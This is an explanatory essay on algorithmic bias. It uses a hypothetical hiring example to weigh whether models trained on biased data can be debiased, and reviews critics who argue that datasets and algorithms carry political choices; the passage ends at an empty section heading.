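# Can an algorithm trained on biased data be debiased, and do a dataset's politics persist?

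## Biased data, biased models and what debiasing would mean

In machine learning, engineers build software from examples instead of writing out its rules. To pick good job applicants or spot abusive messages, they collect past cases with known answers, called training data, and run a program that finds patterns connecting the cases to the answers. Because people produced the training data, it contains prejudice as well as useful knowledge, and a learning program has no general way to separate the two. "Smoking is associated with cancer" and "girls like pink" are both patterns. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) argue in the *Introduction* to their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* that only social norms and moral judgment make the second a stereotype that a system should not learn.

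A large research field tries to remove such bias, often by adding missing examples to the training data, correcting wrong answers or giving some cases more weight. Critics, many of them philosophers and social scientists, doubt that this can succeed. They argue that every dataset contains political choices about what to record and why, that data and algorithm shape each other, and that these choices still affect a model when it is used for new tasks. The two sides often disagree about what "biased" and "debiased" mean before they get to any evidence.

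### How a model learns from examples

A hypothetical firm wants software to screen job applications. It has 1,000 past applications, 500 from men and 500 from women. In each group, 250 people were suited to the job, but the firm doesn't know which ones. Its managers hired all 250 suited men, only 150 of the suited women, and nobody unsuited. The hiring rates in its records are therefore 50% for men and 30% for women.

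Each application is one training example. Its features are the recorded facts, such as years of experience or a test result. Its label is the answer the software should learn to predict, here "hired" or "not hired". The model is a formula that turns features into a score, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that formula. A simple model might multiply experience by one number, multiply the test result by another and add the two. Training changes the parameters step by step to shrink the gap between scores and labels, measured for instance by the sum of the squared differences (with 1 for "hired" and 0 for "not hired"). The score that minimizes this sum is the share of "hired" labels among all examples with the same features, as the textbook's chapter on *Classification* explains.

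Suppose the features separate suited from unsuited applicants perfectly and also include gender. Every suited man then scores 1.0, every suited woman 0.6 (150 out of 250) and everyone else 0. The effect on women depends on how the firm uses the scores. If it has 250 vacancies and fills them from the top, every job goes to a man. If it interviews everybody above 0.5, all 500 suited applicants get through, and the managers' bias remains in the scores but does not affect the decisions. But if the managers had hired 120 suited women instead of 150, every suited woman would score 0.48 and the same cut-off would exclude them all. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) models a biased hiring manager similarly, with a fixed probability that a qualified member of one group receives a negative label. Once more than half of that group's qualified members are labelled negative, the most accurate rule for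 the biased data rejects all of them.

Many developers start with a model that somebody else has pretrained on a large general dataset. In computer vision, that dataset has often been a 1,000-category subset of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Those categories rarely match the developer's task, but the features a model learns from them are useful for other tasks, as the textbook's chapter on *Datasets* describes. Language models are pretrained on text, with the next word as the label. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller dataset, such as the firm's 1,000 applications, and adjusts the model's existing parameters. Prompting leaves the parameters unchanged. A user writes an instruction, perhaps with a few sample cases, and the model produces an answer. Either way, the firm uses a model trained on data that it did not choose and may never inspect. Researchers use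 the term "bias transfer" for cases where the pretrained model's bias survives the adaptation.

### How data can be biased

*Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) defines bias as systematic deviation from some norm or standard, so whether a model is biased depends on the standard chosen. A model that gives suited women a score of 0.6 matches the firm's records exactly, so it has no statistical bias relative to them. But it is badly biased by the standard that equally suited people should get equal scores, and correcting that bias will move it away from the records.

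Unrepresentative sampling is the most familiar fault. If the firm had kept only 20 applications from women, the model would have little data for judging them. Even a sample that mirrors the population can have this problem, because a group that makes up 5% of the population will supply only 5% of the examples. Collecting more data helps with this fault but not with the others. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, imagine two engineers. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles, and it improves when she collects more pictures of women. Her colleague has a model, trained on human ratings of job candidates, that rarely predicts that women are suitable. He collects many more ratings of women, but the model's predictions don't change.

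The colleague's problem is label bias. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, define it as a systematic mismatch between the recorded label and the quantity of interest, where the mismatch differs between groups. In the hiring example, the label agrees with true suitability for all 500 men but only 400 of the 500 women (80%). Adding data on 10,000 more women judged by the same managers would leave a suited woman's score at 0.6.

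Li and colleagues add that nobody can establish label bias from the data alone. The firm's hiring totals would be the same if only 150 women had been suited and the managers had made no mistakes. Establishing bias requires outside knowledge, such as a second assessment of the rejected applicants.

The firm might give up on its managers' decisions and predict something that looks harder, such as sales closed in the first two years. It would then run into the problem of the poor proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the one of interest. Sales figures can be correct to the penny and still be a bad measure of ability, if customers prefer to buy from men or if the office is hostile to women. Police arrests are a similar stand-in for crime. Li and colleagues class this as one kind of label bias. It deserves a separate name because the remedy is different: more careful judges can fix a wrong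 label, whereas a poor proxy calls for measuring something else. ("Proxy" has a second use in this field, for a feature that reveals which group a person belongs to.)

Finally, data can accurately record the results of an injustice. Suppose that only 150 of the women really were suited, because local employers had for years kept women out of the apprenticeship that the job requires. The sample is complete and every label is true, yet a model trained on it will extend the old exclusion to the next set of applicants. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias. Their example is an image search for "CEO" in 2018, when women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies. Better measurement cannot settle whether 5% of the pictures should show women.

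### Three measures of fairness

The selection rate is the share of a group that a model or a manager picks. Equal selection rates are also called demographic parity. The true positive rate is the share of suited people who get picked, and the false positive rate is the share of unsuited people who do. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, named equal true positive rates "equal opportunity" and used "equalized odds" for the stricter requirement that false positive rates match as well. Four ways of hiring from the same 1,000 applicants show how one rate can be equal across groups while another is not (men's figures come first).

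| Hires | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 suited men, 150 suited women (the managers' choice) | 50% / 30% | 100% / 60% | 0% / 0% |
| The same, plus 100 unsuited women | 50% / 50% | 100% / 60% | 0% / 40% |
| 150 suited men, 150 suited women | 30% / 30% | 60% / 60% | 0% / 0% |
| All 250 suited men and all 250 suited women | 50% / 50% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |

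Adding 100 unsuited women equalises the selection rates but does nothing for the 100 suited women whom the managers turned down. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity for this reason, as it permits careful selection in one group and careless selection in the other. Hiring 150 from each group passes all three tests, but only because 100 suited men are now turned down too. Abeba Birhane notes in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) that fairness measures often achieve equality this way, by making some groups worse off and none better off.

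The last row satisfies every criterion because the two groups have the same number of suited people. If 250 men and 150 women were suited, hiring exactly those 400 would violate demographic parity, and Hardt and colleagues object to the measure for this reason as well.

The other two measures require knowing who was suited, but the firm has only its records of who was hired. Measured against those records, the managers' choices look perfect, with a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups. Hiring all 500 suited people would look like a mistake, because 100 of the 350 women marked "not hired" would count as false positives, a rate of 29% against zero for men. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) warns more generally that a model can appear to satisfy a fairness measure when the measure has inherited the bias of the labels.

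### Why deleting the gender column fails

An obvious remedy is to withhold gender from the model. This works in the simple example because suitability is the only feature left, so every suited applicant, man or woman, scores 0.8 (400 hired out of 500).

Real applications contain more information. Suppose we add a column for career breaks, and 200 of the 250 suited women have had one but only 50 of the 250 suited men. Suppose also that the managers rejected suited women at the same rate with or without a break. Among suited people with a break, they hired 120 women and 50 men, or 170 out of 250, which gives a score of 0.68. Among those without a break, they hired 30 women and 200 men, which gives a score of 0.92. The average suited woman now scores 0.73 and the average suited man 0.87, although the model never received anybody's gender. The 50 suited men with career breaks also score only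 0.68, even though the managers hired all of them.

That single proxy brings back more than a third of the original gap of 0.4. Further columns, such as sports, school and choice of words, bring back more, since many weak clues add up to an accurate guess. Hardt and colleagues call such clues redundant encodings. Deleting them all is rarely a good solution, because some of them are relevant to the job. In the textbook's example, the age at which a person started programming correlates with gender but is also some evidence of skill.

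### Where to intervene

Engineers can act at three points. They can change the data before training, for example by relabelling rejected women whom a second panel finds suited, or by counting the 150 hired women more heavily. Later users can then train any model they like on the repaired data, but the repair depends on a correct diagnosis of what was wrong. Engineers can also change the training itself, adding a penalty that grows with the gap between groups in selection rates or error rates. This can give the best balance of accuracy and fairness, but it requires access to the raw data and the training process. Or they can leave the model as it is and adjust its outputs, say with a cut-off of 0.9 for men and 0.5 for women. This works even on a model that the firm bought and cannot inspect, but the usual objection is that it explicitly treats people differently by group.

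None of these options touches the workplace that the applicants would enter, or the decision to screen people by software in the first place.

### What "debiased" might mean

When researchers call a model debiased, they most often mean that some rate is equal across groups. This is easy to check once the measure and the labels are fixed, but it can guarantee little, as the table shows.

In a more ambitious sense, debiasing means recovering the correct labels. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* assumes that unbiased labels exist but nobody observes them, because a biased agent has overwritten them, and it aims to train a model as if they were available. In the hiring example, that model would treat all 250 suited women as suited. This aim makes sense only where there is a fact about which label is correct. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with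 Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, point out that even with correct labels, the features may omit something relevant to the outcome that is more common in one gender. The model then uses signs of gender elsewhere in the application as a proxy for the missing fact, so two otherwise identical applicants can get different scores.

"Debiased" can also mean that no trace of group membership remains inside the model. An auditor can test for this by training a second model to guess gender from the first one's internal numbers, but if it fails to find a trace, a different test might still find one. Removing every trace forces equal selection rates when everyone faces the same cut-off, so it can conflict with correct labels. If 250 men and 150 women really are suited, an accurate model's scores must carry some information about gender.

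The most demanding meaning of debiasing is that no contestable political choice remains. People at the firm decided that "suited" includes working late at short notice, that the form would offer two genders, and that past employees were the right people to learn from. A model could meet the other three standards with those decisions intact. Some critics hold that no dataset can be free of such choices. If so, this kind of debiasing is impossible, and the useful question is who gets to make the choices.

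"Political" here refers to power and purpose, meaning whose interests a category or label serves and who had a say in it. For example, Barocas and colleagues describe creditworthiness as a concept that came out of lenders' need to decide whom to lend to, not a property that people simply have or lack. Partisan leaning is narrower, as when a language model answers questions about taxes or immigration more like the supporters of one party than of another. Developers might remove such a leaning completely and still have a model whose categories and goals suit the organisation that paid for it.

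## The argument that no dataset is politically neutral

Somebody has to decide what counts as data before anyone can collect it. Geoffrey Bowker, who studies the history of information systems, called the phrase "raw data" an oxymoron in 2005, and the media historian Lisa Gitelman took his remark as the title of a 2013 collection of essays. Ciston (2025), in a critical field guide to machine learning datasets, gives the example of an infrared camera, which records the heat of a face but not the colour of the eyes. Whoever chose the camera has therefore already limited what anyone can do with the pictures.

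The argument that no dataset is politically neutral concerns four decisions: what to record, which categories to use, who attaches the labels and what the data are for. There is nothing sinister in making these decisions, but the argument gets its force from data about people, where the choices made can favour some people at the expense of others.

### Four decisions behind a dataset

The hypothetical firm's application form has a field for years of experience but none for years spent caring for relatives, because nobody thought of caregiving as a qualification. Correcting the labels later cannot supply the missing information. Governments also choose what to record. Ciston cites research on how European states register migrants, which found that the states recorded "education level" and "marital status" in differing detail. The researchers traced the differences to how each state saw the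 people it was registering.

The best-known critique of categories is *Excavating AI*, by a media scholar and an artist (Crawford and Paglen, 2019). They divide an image dataset into three layers: the overall taxonomy, the classes within it and the individual labelled pictures. They find politics in all three. ImageNet took its taxonomy from WordNet, a database of English words from the 1980s. In this taxonomy, "male body" and "female body" are natural objects, which implies that no other kind of body is natural. At the class level, ImageNet had 2,833 classes of person, including "debtor" and "loser", and separate classes for assistant and associate professors, although academic rank isn't visible in a face. Among the individual pictures, one of a pregnant woman asleep on a plane was labelled "snob".

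Even a more careful worker could not have got these labels right, because a photograph does not show whether someone is a debtor. However, Crawford and Paglen say that ImageNet's annual competition used a subset without the "person" category, and they had to train their own model to see what those classes would do. They show that the dataset contained a view of people, but not that this view reached models in ordinary use.

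In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) interviewed data labellers in Argentina and Venezuela. The Argentines earned about US$1.80 an hour, and workers on online platforms risk a ban if they ignore instructions. Workers in that position have little room to impose their opinions. The client writes the instructions, decides which labels are available and may relabel the results afterwards. Engineers concerned about labelling tend to focus on the labellers' prejudices, but a method that corrects only those leaves the client's assumptions in place.

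A dataset can also keep its purpose after its bias is corrected. After critics showed that IBM's facial recognition often failed on people with darker skin, the company collected almost a million photographs from Flickr and balanced them by skin tone, facial structure, age and gender. Crawford and Paglen object that the people in the photographs didn't know about the project, that three online workers guessed each person's gender from two options, and that the dataset would mainly make surveillance more efficient. Balancing the photographs was a real improvement, but it didn't address these objections.

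### The dispute over the JAFFE faces

Crawford and Paglen's first detailed example was JAFFE, a much smaller dataset in which ten Japanese women pose six facial expressions and a neutral face. They wrote that its purpose was to help machines recognise emotions, and that it assumed a fixed relationship between a woman's expression and her true feelings.

Michael Lyons, who created JAFFE with two colleagues in 1996, says that almost all of this is false. In *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020), he explains that the team wanted to compare a mathematical model of vision with human perception and trained no machine learning system. The sequel, *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021), adds that 60 Japanese women rated every picture on all six emotion words, and that a file supplied with the images includes a warning that expressions are always mixtures. Nobody claimed to know what the people photographed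 felt. Lyons calls the essay's account a straw man and objects that it puts photographs taken in a laboratory, with consent, in the same category as pictures scraped from the internet.

He also objects to Crawford and Paglen's conduct. They criticised ImageNet for using people's pictures without their knowledge, yet they showed the JAFFE women's faces at exhibitions in Milan and Paris without asking them. The journal that published the later version of *Excavating AI* (2021) removed one figure and replaced part of another because of concerns about copyright and consent.

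Lyons acknowledges that he is defending his own work, but he is the best witness to why he made the dataset, and the accompanying file supports his account. Much of the critique still holds. Other researchers did use JAFFE as a training set, first in a project that Lyons joined, which trained a neural network to treat the requested pose as the right answer. The assumption that Crawford and Paglen read into the dataset was introduced when it was reused. This fits the thesis that data and algorithms shape each other better than the idea that a dataset's politics are fixed at the start. Lyons's figures also show how much the labels depend on who assigns them. In a later study, 82% of Japanese participants classified one of the poses as anger, but only 34% of Americans did.

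### Power, and whether to build the system at all

In 2015 Facebook cancelled the accounts of hundreds of Indigenous users in North America because its algorithm did not recognise their names as real. Miceli and colleagues say that adding more such names to the training data would not be wrong, but would still leave Facebook deciding what a real name is and whether people need one to have an account. They prefer to speak of power rather than bias, because "bias" suggests a deviation from some correct state and draws attention away from whoever defines that state. They say a system is always debiased according to somebody and for somebody, though they accept that debiasing sometimes reduces harm.

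Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum went further in a 2018 essay, calling the effort to solve bias "a seductive diversion". As Miceli and colleagues present the argument, engineers promise to clean the data while conceding that the bias comes from society, so the work will never end, and meanwhile nobody asks whether the system should exist. In the standard example, facial recognition, adding darker faces to the training data makes the software more accurate for people with dark skin but also makes police surveillance of them more effective. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, discusses a worse case, a 2016 attempt to predict "criminality" from identity photographs. Convictions partly reflect whom the police choose to suspect, which a better-balanced collection of faces would not change.

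The strength of the objection depends on what would happen without the system. If a city doesn't use facial recognition, no human workforce will identify everyone in its crowds instead, but if the firm doesn't use hiring software, its biased managers will keep making the hiring decisions.

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein discuss cases of the second kind. A manager may not know, or may not say, why she rejected an applicant. With an algorithm, investigators can examine the training data, the outcome it predicts and the features it uses, and rerun it with one of these changed. Kleinberg et al. still call it naive, "even dangerous", to confuse "algorithmic" with "objective", and they locate the weak point in the people who choose the outcome, the features and the training sample.

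These are largely the decisions that critics object to, and Kleinberg and his co-authors see an advantage in recording them where others can challenge them. This helps only if someone keeps the records and outsiders are allowed to see them. According to Miceli and colleagues, companies that commission datasets often treat this information as a trade secret.

### The neutrality fallacy

Whether a repair counts as a correction or as favouritism depends on what one takes as the starting point. The distinction matters in European Union law, which requires employers to avoid discrimination but lets them actively favour a disadvantaged group ("positive action") only under strict conditions. The EU's Court of Justice has struck down a rule that gave equally qualified women automatic priority. If the original data were neutral, any adjustment for gender would look like such a preference.

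Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Neutrality Fallacy*, argue that people wrongly assume neutrality at three stages. They assume that the data measure what they are supposed to measure, that the model is equally accurate for everyone, and that accurate predictions lead to neutral decisions. Austria's employment service illustrates the third assumption. It used a model to predict job seekers' prospects and gave less support to those with the best or worst chances, describing the system as objective. Sweden uses statistical profiling to give the people with the worst chances extra help, so the same forecast could support either policy. Weerts and colleagues add that treating the existing state of society as the baseline is another version of the fallacy.

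Crawford and Paglen treat the lack of neutrality as a reason to doubt repair. Weerts and colleagues conclude from it that repair is a duty, because leaving the firm's labels alone is also a choice, and one that gives men an unfair advantage. But they think some repairs are much better than others. Enforcing equal selection rates or collecting more data of the same kind leaves the firm's wrong labels uncorrected. It can help to choose a target variable closer to the quantity of interest, or to model explicitly how the measurement went wrong.

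### "The same person of the other sex"

A common way to test for discrimination is to ask what would have happened to the same applicant if she had been a man. Some debiasing methods use a similar idea, adding a copy of each training example with the gender swapped. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that the question has no clear meaning.

The criticism is aimed at a way of reasoning with causal diagrams, and its main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The gap disappeared within individual departments. It arose overall because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws one arrow from sex to choice of department, another from department to admission, and a third directly from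 sex to admission. He interprets only the third as intentional discrimination. Measuring it means holding the department fixed and changing the applicant's sex. This assumes modularity, meaning that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that can be altered without disturbing the others.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that some of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is. A rock can cause a window to break because the rock exists independently of the window. Catholicism doesn't cause belief in the resurrection in this way, because that belief is part of what makes it Catholicism. They argue that the social pattern that leads more men than women into mathematics is likewise part of what sex is. Without any such patterns, sex would be just a bodily trait, like attached earlobes. Rejecting applicants because of their earlobes would be irrational and unkind, but it would not be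 discrimination in the usual sense, because earlobes don't affect how society treats a person elsewhere.

The same difficulty arises in the hiring data, where most of the suited women had taken a career break and most of the suited men had not. If an engineer creates a male copy of one of those women and keeps the break, the copy is an unusual man, and managers may read his break differently from hers. If the engineer removes the break, the copy has had a different career. The dataset doesn't determine which copy counts as "the same person".

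This is a serious problem for methods that remove everything connected with sex and treat what is left as the real applicant. Other methods avoid it. A second panel can reassess the rejected women without imagining any of them as men. An experimenter can also send employers identical applications under men's and women's names and count the replies, which measures how employers react to the names and doesn't depend on any theory of what sex is. The argument also depends on a view of sex as socially constituted that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not defend systematically in the paper. A reader who regards choice of department as an ordinary effect of upbringing can keep Pearl's diagram.

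### Are all datasets equally biased?

Some statements of the critique are sweeping. Miceli and colleagues write that "data always remains biased", and Crawford and Paglen that there is no easy technical fix. Every dataset embodies choices, but it does not follow that all datasets are equally biased, just as a straight ruler measures more accurately than a warped one even though someone chose the length of the centimetre.

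Suppose the second panel corrects the labels of the 100 suited women whom the managers rejected. The new dataset contains as many political choices as the old one, since it uses the same form, the same two genders and the same definition of "suited". By that definition, the correction has removed 100 errors, all of which had counted against women.

The stronger conclusion needs a further premise, perhaps that comparing datasets is worthless unless the standard behind the comparison is free of politics. Miceli and colleagues come close to this when they say that there is no apolitical standpoint from which to call out bias. But critics can hardly accept this premise, because they too need a standard to say that Facebook wronged its Indigenous users. Miceli and colleagues also object that defining data bias as distortion relative to a reference sample presupposes an absolute truth. The definition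 need not presuppose one, because the second panel only has to be better than the managers at judging who was suited.

Another possible premise is that the choices debiasing leaves in place always matter more than the faults it removes. This is plausible for facial recognition used by an abusive police force, but much less so for blood oxygen monitors, which Stinson describes as calibrated for lighter skin and prone to miss dangerous oxygen levels in people with darker skin. Better calibration data would help those patients whatever politics remained in the design, so the premise has to be argued case by case.

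Many critics who argue that no dataset is neutral still think some datasets are better than others. In *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Leavy, O'Sullivan and Siapera (2020) argue that every dataset about people reflects some worldview. But they grant that changing the data has reduced bias in narrowly defined contexts, and they advise curators to choose deliberately which ideas of race, gender and class a system should learn, which makes sense only if some datasets are better than others.

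### Does bias come only from the data?

Other critics doubt that the data are the whole problem, even in a technical sense. The dispute became public in June 2020, when a program for sharpening blurred photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said that the program had learned mainly from pictures of white people, and that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African.

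Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, objected that biased datasets don't account for all the harms of machine learning. LeCun answered that he had never called data the only cause. They were partly talking about different things, since LeCun was explaining one program's output and Gebru meant harm in general, including "who has data, who doesn't have data", as she said in an interview that Miceli and colleagues quote.

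Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in 2021 that the technical claim was also wrong. Engineers choose a model's structure, the error that training minimises and various settings, and each choice expresses a preference about how the finished model will behave. Stinson develops the point with cases where the data are accurate. In 2020 school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and then ran short of teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. The list of names had no error to repair, and the alphabetical rule did harm only once it determined who went without a teacher.

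A second example is k-means, a standard algorithm for sorting points into groups. It places a chosen number of centres to minimise the sum of the squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. Suppose a town uses it to site two clinics along a road, with fifty people living at kilometre 0, fifty at kilometre 10 and two at kilometre 25. The algorithm puts one clinic at kilometre 0 and the other at kilometre 10.6. The two people at kilometre 25 must travel 14.4 kilometres, while nobody else travels more than 0.6.

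Clinics at kilometres 5 and 25 would suit the outlying pair perfectly, but a hundred people would travel 5 kilometres each, and the sum of squares would rise from about 433 to 2,500. The data are complete and correct under both plans, so it is the decision to add up everyone's distances that disadvantages the small group. Stinson cites work by Ghadiri and colleagues, who changed the objective so that a small, distant group gets its own centre. In the town, this would lengthen the journeys of the hundred people on the rest of the road, so choosing the new objective is also a value judgement.

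Stinson's title comes from a protest over school grades. When the pandemic cancelled Britain's A-level exams in 2020, an algorithm adjusted teachers' grades, partly according to each school's past results. If no pupil at a school had ever received the top grade, nobody there could get it that year, however good their own record. Pupils at state schools tended to lose marks, and those at private schools were more likely to gain them. Stinson says the fault lay in the model, because the historical results were complete and probably less biased than the teachers' grades. A defender of LeCun's view could answer that a school's history was the wrong data for judging an individual, but it became the wrong data only because of how the model used it.

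## The argument that data and algorithms constitute each other

The political geographer Louise Amoore and several co-authors think that data and algorithm are as hard to separate in all machine learning as they were in the A-level case. In their view, each makes the other what it is, so cleaning one changes the other, and a trained model carries something of its old data into every new use. The fullest statement of this argument is *Politics of data reuse in machine learning systems* (Thylstrup, Hansen and colleagues, 2022), which Amoore co-wrote. If they are right, a firm that buys a pretrained model and fine-tunes it on carefully corrected applications has dealt with only part of its problem.

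They don't set the argument out in steps, but it comes to roughly this:

1. A deep learning model learns its features from data. Engineers do not write them in advance.
2. The task and the algorithm determine what counts as data, as a right answer and as an error.
3. Whoever reuses a trained model also reuses what earlier data left in it.
4. Some of what earlier data left in it is political.
5. Therefore the political features of old datasets reach new domains, even if the data collected there are sound.

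Thylstrup and colleagues focus mostly on how models learn and how engineers reuse them, and largely assume that the surviving traces are political.

### Learned features and reused layers

*The deep border* (Amoore, 2021) contrasts rules written by officials with deep neural networks, which pass each input through many layers of simple calculations and learn from examples what to look for. A border agency's older software might have contained a rule that a traveller is high risk if they have nationality X and have been to country Y. A lawyer can read that rule and object to the part about nationality, but a neural network may contain no such part.

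In *Machine learning political orders* (2022), Amoore quotes the computer scientists Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton on these layers. The first layer of an image network typically detects edges, the second detects arrangements of edges, and the third may combine these into parts of familiar objects. Nearly every picture has edges, so engineers often keep a trained network's early layers and train only the later ones for a new task. Data scientists tend to regard the early layers as not specific to any subject. Thylstrup and colleagues disagree, writing that the traces of a network's earlier learning "determine how it behaves in the new domain".

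One of their examples is the World Food Programme's partnership with Palantir, an American software company that also works in policing and defence. The UN agency said there was no cause for concern because Palantir would not see information about the people receiving aid. Thylstrup and colleagues answer that even non-personal data about refugees' movements raise political questions, because the data may affect Palantir's models and, through them, its other work. By the same reasoning, a company could return all the patient records it had borrowed from a health service and still keep the model they had improved. The researchers did not examine Palantir's models, so the example illustrates their concern but does not confirm it.

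*A world model* (Amoore, Campolo and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to language models. A few years ago, developers fine-tuned a general model on the literature of one field to produce specialised versions, such as BioBERT for biology and FinBERT for finance. Now a user can often write a prompt instead. Critics of an immigration agency's model used to ask whether the agency's own data were biased, but an agency that only prompts a model has no training data of its own to examine.

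### How one laboratory made its right answers

A "ground truth" is a dataset that pairs inputs with the answers engineers will count as correct. For *We get the algorithms of our ground truths*, Jaton (2017) watched a European computer science laboratory make one. From November 2013 to June 2014, he followed three researchers working on saliency detection software, which finds the parts of a picture that viewers notice first.

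People disagree about what catches the eye, so for years nobody could score an algorithm on ordinary photographs. In 2007 Liu and colleagues changed the problem to finding the single most salient object in a picture. They collected about 130,000 pictures, kept 20,840 that seemed to them to contain just one such object, and had three people each draw a rectangle around it. They then removed the disagreement from the data by dropping the pictures on which the rectangles didn't overlap enough.

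Other laboratories adopted the dataset and competed on it. Its rectangles also affected which results counted as accurate, since software that traced an object's outline closely could score worse than cruder software that filled the whole rectangle.

The researchers whom Jaton followed wanted an algorithm that could handle cluttered pictures, include faces and rank several objects by importance. No existing ground truth contained such answers, so they gathered 800 pictures, 632 of them with faces, and paid online workers about $950 to mark what stood out. They chose the pictures with the future algorithm in mind. One researcher wanted to leave out a basketball photograph because viewers might look at a player they recognised, and the team did not want to model fame. They then worked out the algorithm's numerical features from 250 of the pictures and tested it on the rest, where it outperformed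 every published rival.

Reviewers rejected the paper because the team had tested the algorithm only on the team's own ground truth. The team had avoided the older datasets, where algorithms designed for those datasets would have performed better. A year later, the team presented the same work mainly as a new ground truth, with the algorithm as an illustration, and won a prize at a smaller conference.

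Jaton goes too far in concluding that algorithms built on ground truths with different targets are simply different, and that neither can be called more efficient. The team could have run each algorithm on each dataset and reported all the scores, as the reviewers wanted, and someone with cluttered holiday photographs would then have known which to choose. But the case shows people building the problem, the data and the algorithm together, shaping each with the others in mind. It is also unusually favourable to the thesis, because "salient" is so vague. Jaton himself says that engineers have much less trouble agreeing on what is a car or a face. The hiring firm's "suited" is probably closer to "salient" than to "car".

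Algorithms trained on unlabelled data still need a ground truth. In *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Jaton points out that the developers of generative AI use human-made answers to evaluate these algorithms.

### Barad's "entanglement"

Thylstrup and colleagues take their central term from Karen Barad, a physicist turned philosopher. In quantum physics, two particles are entangled when separate descriptions of each cannot capture the state of the pair. Barad extended this idea to reality in general, claiming that things get their boundaries from a larger arrangement rather than having fixed boundaries before they interact. That arrangement includes the instruments and the people using them. Barad calls the drawing of such a boundary an "agential cut".

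In machine learning, this means that a photograph on somebody's hard drive becomes training data only when people, algorithms and computers use it for something. The same photograph can be an example of a smile in one system and of a wanted face in another. The argument does not depend on quantum effects in computers.

Taken literally, though, the idea is hard to reconcile with the claim that data leave traces in a model. A trace has to come from something that existed earlier, and if data do not exist before their use in a model, no earlier dataset could have left one. A follower of Barad could answer that every arrangement permits some cut, and that once we have made one, we can call the old data a cause and the model's behaviour an effect. But an engineer makes the same cut when she changes the training data, keeps the algorithm fixed and compares the results, so her cut is legitimate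 if the critic's is.

### Three claims in one

The word "entanglement" covers three claims that need different kinds of evidence. The causal claim is that traces of old data change a model's behaviour on new tasks. The constitutive claim is that bias can be defined only for a particular pairing of data and model. The governance claim is that nobody can trace or withdraw data once a model has learned from them. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, fine-tuning might erase every trace of the old data, and bias could still depend on the pairing.

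Defenders of the constitutive claim often appeal to a 1980 result by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who showed that a program with no assumptions beyond its examples cannot deal with new cases. Such a program could store the firm's 1,000 applications and return the recorded decision whenever an identical one arrived, but it would have no basis for judging any other applicant. To generalise, it needs a preference for some patterns over others, such as simple formulas over complicated ones. Mitchell called this preference "bias", in a sense that has nothing to do with prejudice. Jaton (2021), in *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism*, concludes that "a bias-free ML algorithm is an oxymoron". Amoore made a similar remark in a 2018 interview with Krystian Woznicki, *The politics of artificial intelligence*, and added that adjusting the training data or the source code cannot simply end discrimination.

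That last step doesn't follow, because a preference for simple formulas is different from a preference for men. Jaton distinguishes these two meanings of "bias" and says that people must fight harmful biases, while Amoore's remark conflates them.

The constitutive claim has better support in cases where the same records are harmless in one system and harmful in another. Amoore describes software that clusters people by how close their data are to other people's. It can move a visa applicant into or out of a "non-compliant" cluster when strangers' data arrive, even if the applicant's own record has not changed. Nobody could judge whether that record was biased without knowing which system would use it and which other people it would sort.

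Even if bias belongs to the pairing of data and model, repair is still possible, because engineers can change the data, keep the model fixed and measure the pair again. But if data and algorithms constitute each other, no one can certify that a dataset is unbiased for every later use. No experiment could settle whether they do, because every result would measure some pairing, and supporters and critics of the claim could each describe it in their own terms.

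Thylstrup and colleagues illustrate the governance claim with an analogy from Facebook. In a leaked document that Motherboard reported on, the company's privacy engineers compared user data to ink poured into a lake and asked, "How do you put that ink back in the bottle?" They were writing about data moving through company systems, not about the parameters of trained models. The engineers wrote that Facebook could not confidently promise to keep particular data from being used for a particular purpose. Facebook had earlier taken phone numbers that people supplied to secure their accounts and used them for friend suggestions and advertising. The company replied that the analogy left out its "extensive processes and controls", such as a flag that stays attached to a user's data when the user has opted out of its use in advertising. Better records could solve much of this problem, though keeping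 them would take resources.

The influence of particular examples is harder to remove from a trained model. Anyone who knows the average of 1,000 salaries, and one of the salaries, can work out the average of the other 999. A neural network does not allow this kind of subtraction, because each training step starts from the parameters the previous steps produced, so an early example slightly affects everything after it. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the unwanted examples, which is expensive and possible only if someone knows which examples they were.

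Amoore said in *Why Machine Learning is Political with Louise Amoore*, an episode of the podcast The Good Robot, that when developers build on one another's models, "one can never fully detect the lineage". This fairly describes much current practice, but a developer with complete records would be a counterexample. The governance claim can therefore be partly tested, unlike the constitutive claim. Even retraining might not satisfy its defenders, since the engineers may have chosen the network's structure and settings because these worked well on the old data.

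Amoore and colleagues also argue that a generated face falls between the pictures in the training set, so a racist output "may never be traceable" to any of them. That is plausible, but repairing the model doesn't require tracing the output to a single picture. An engineer can change the proportions of whole groups of pictures and see whether the outputs change.

### What the causal claim predicts

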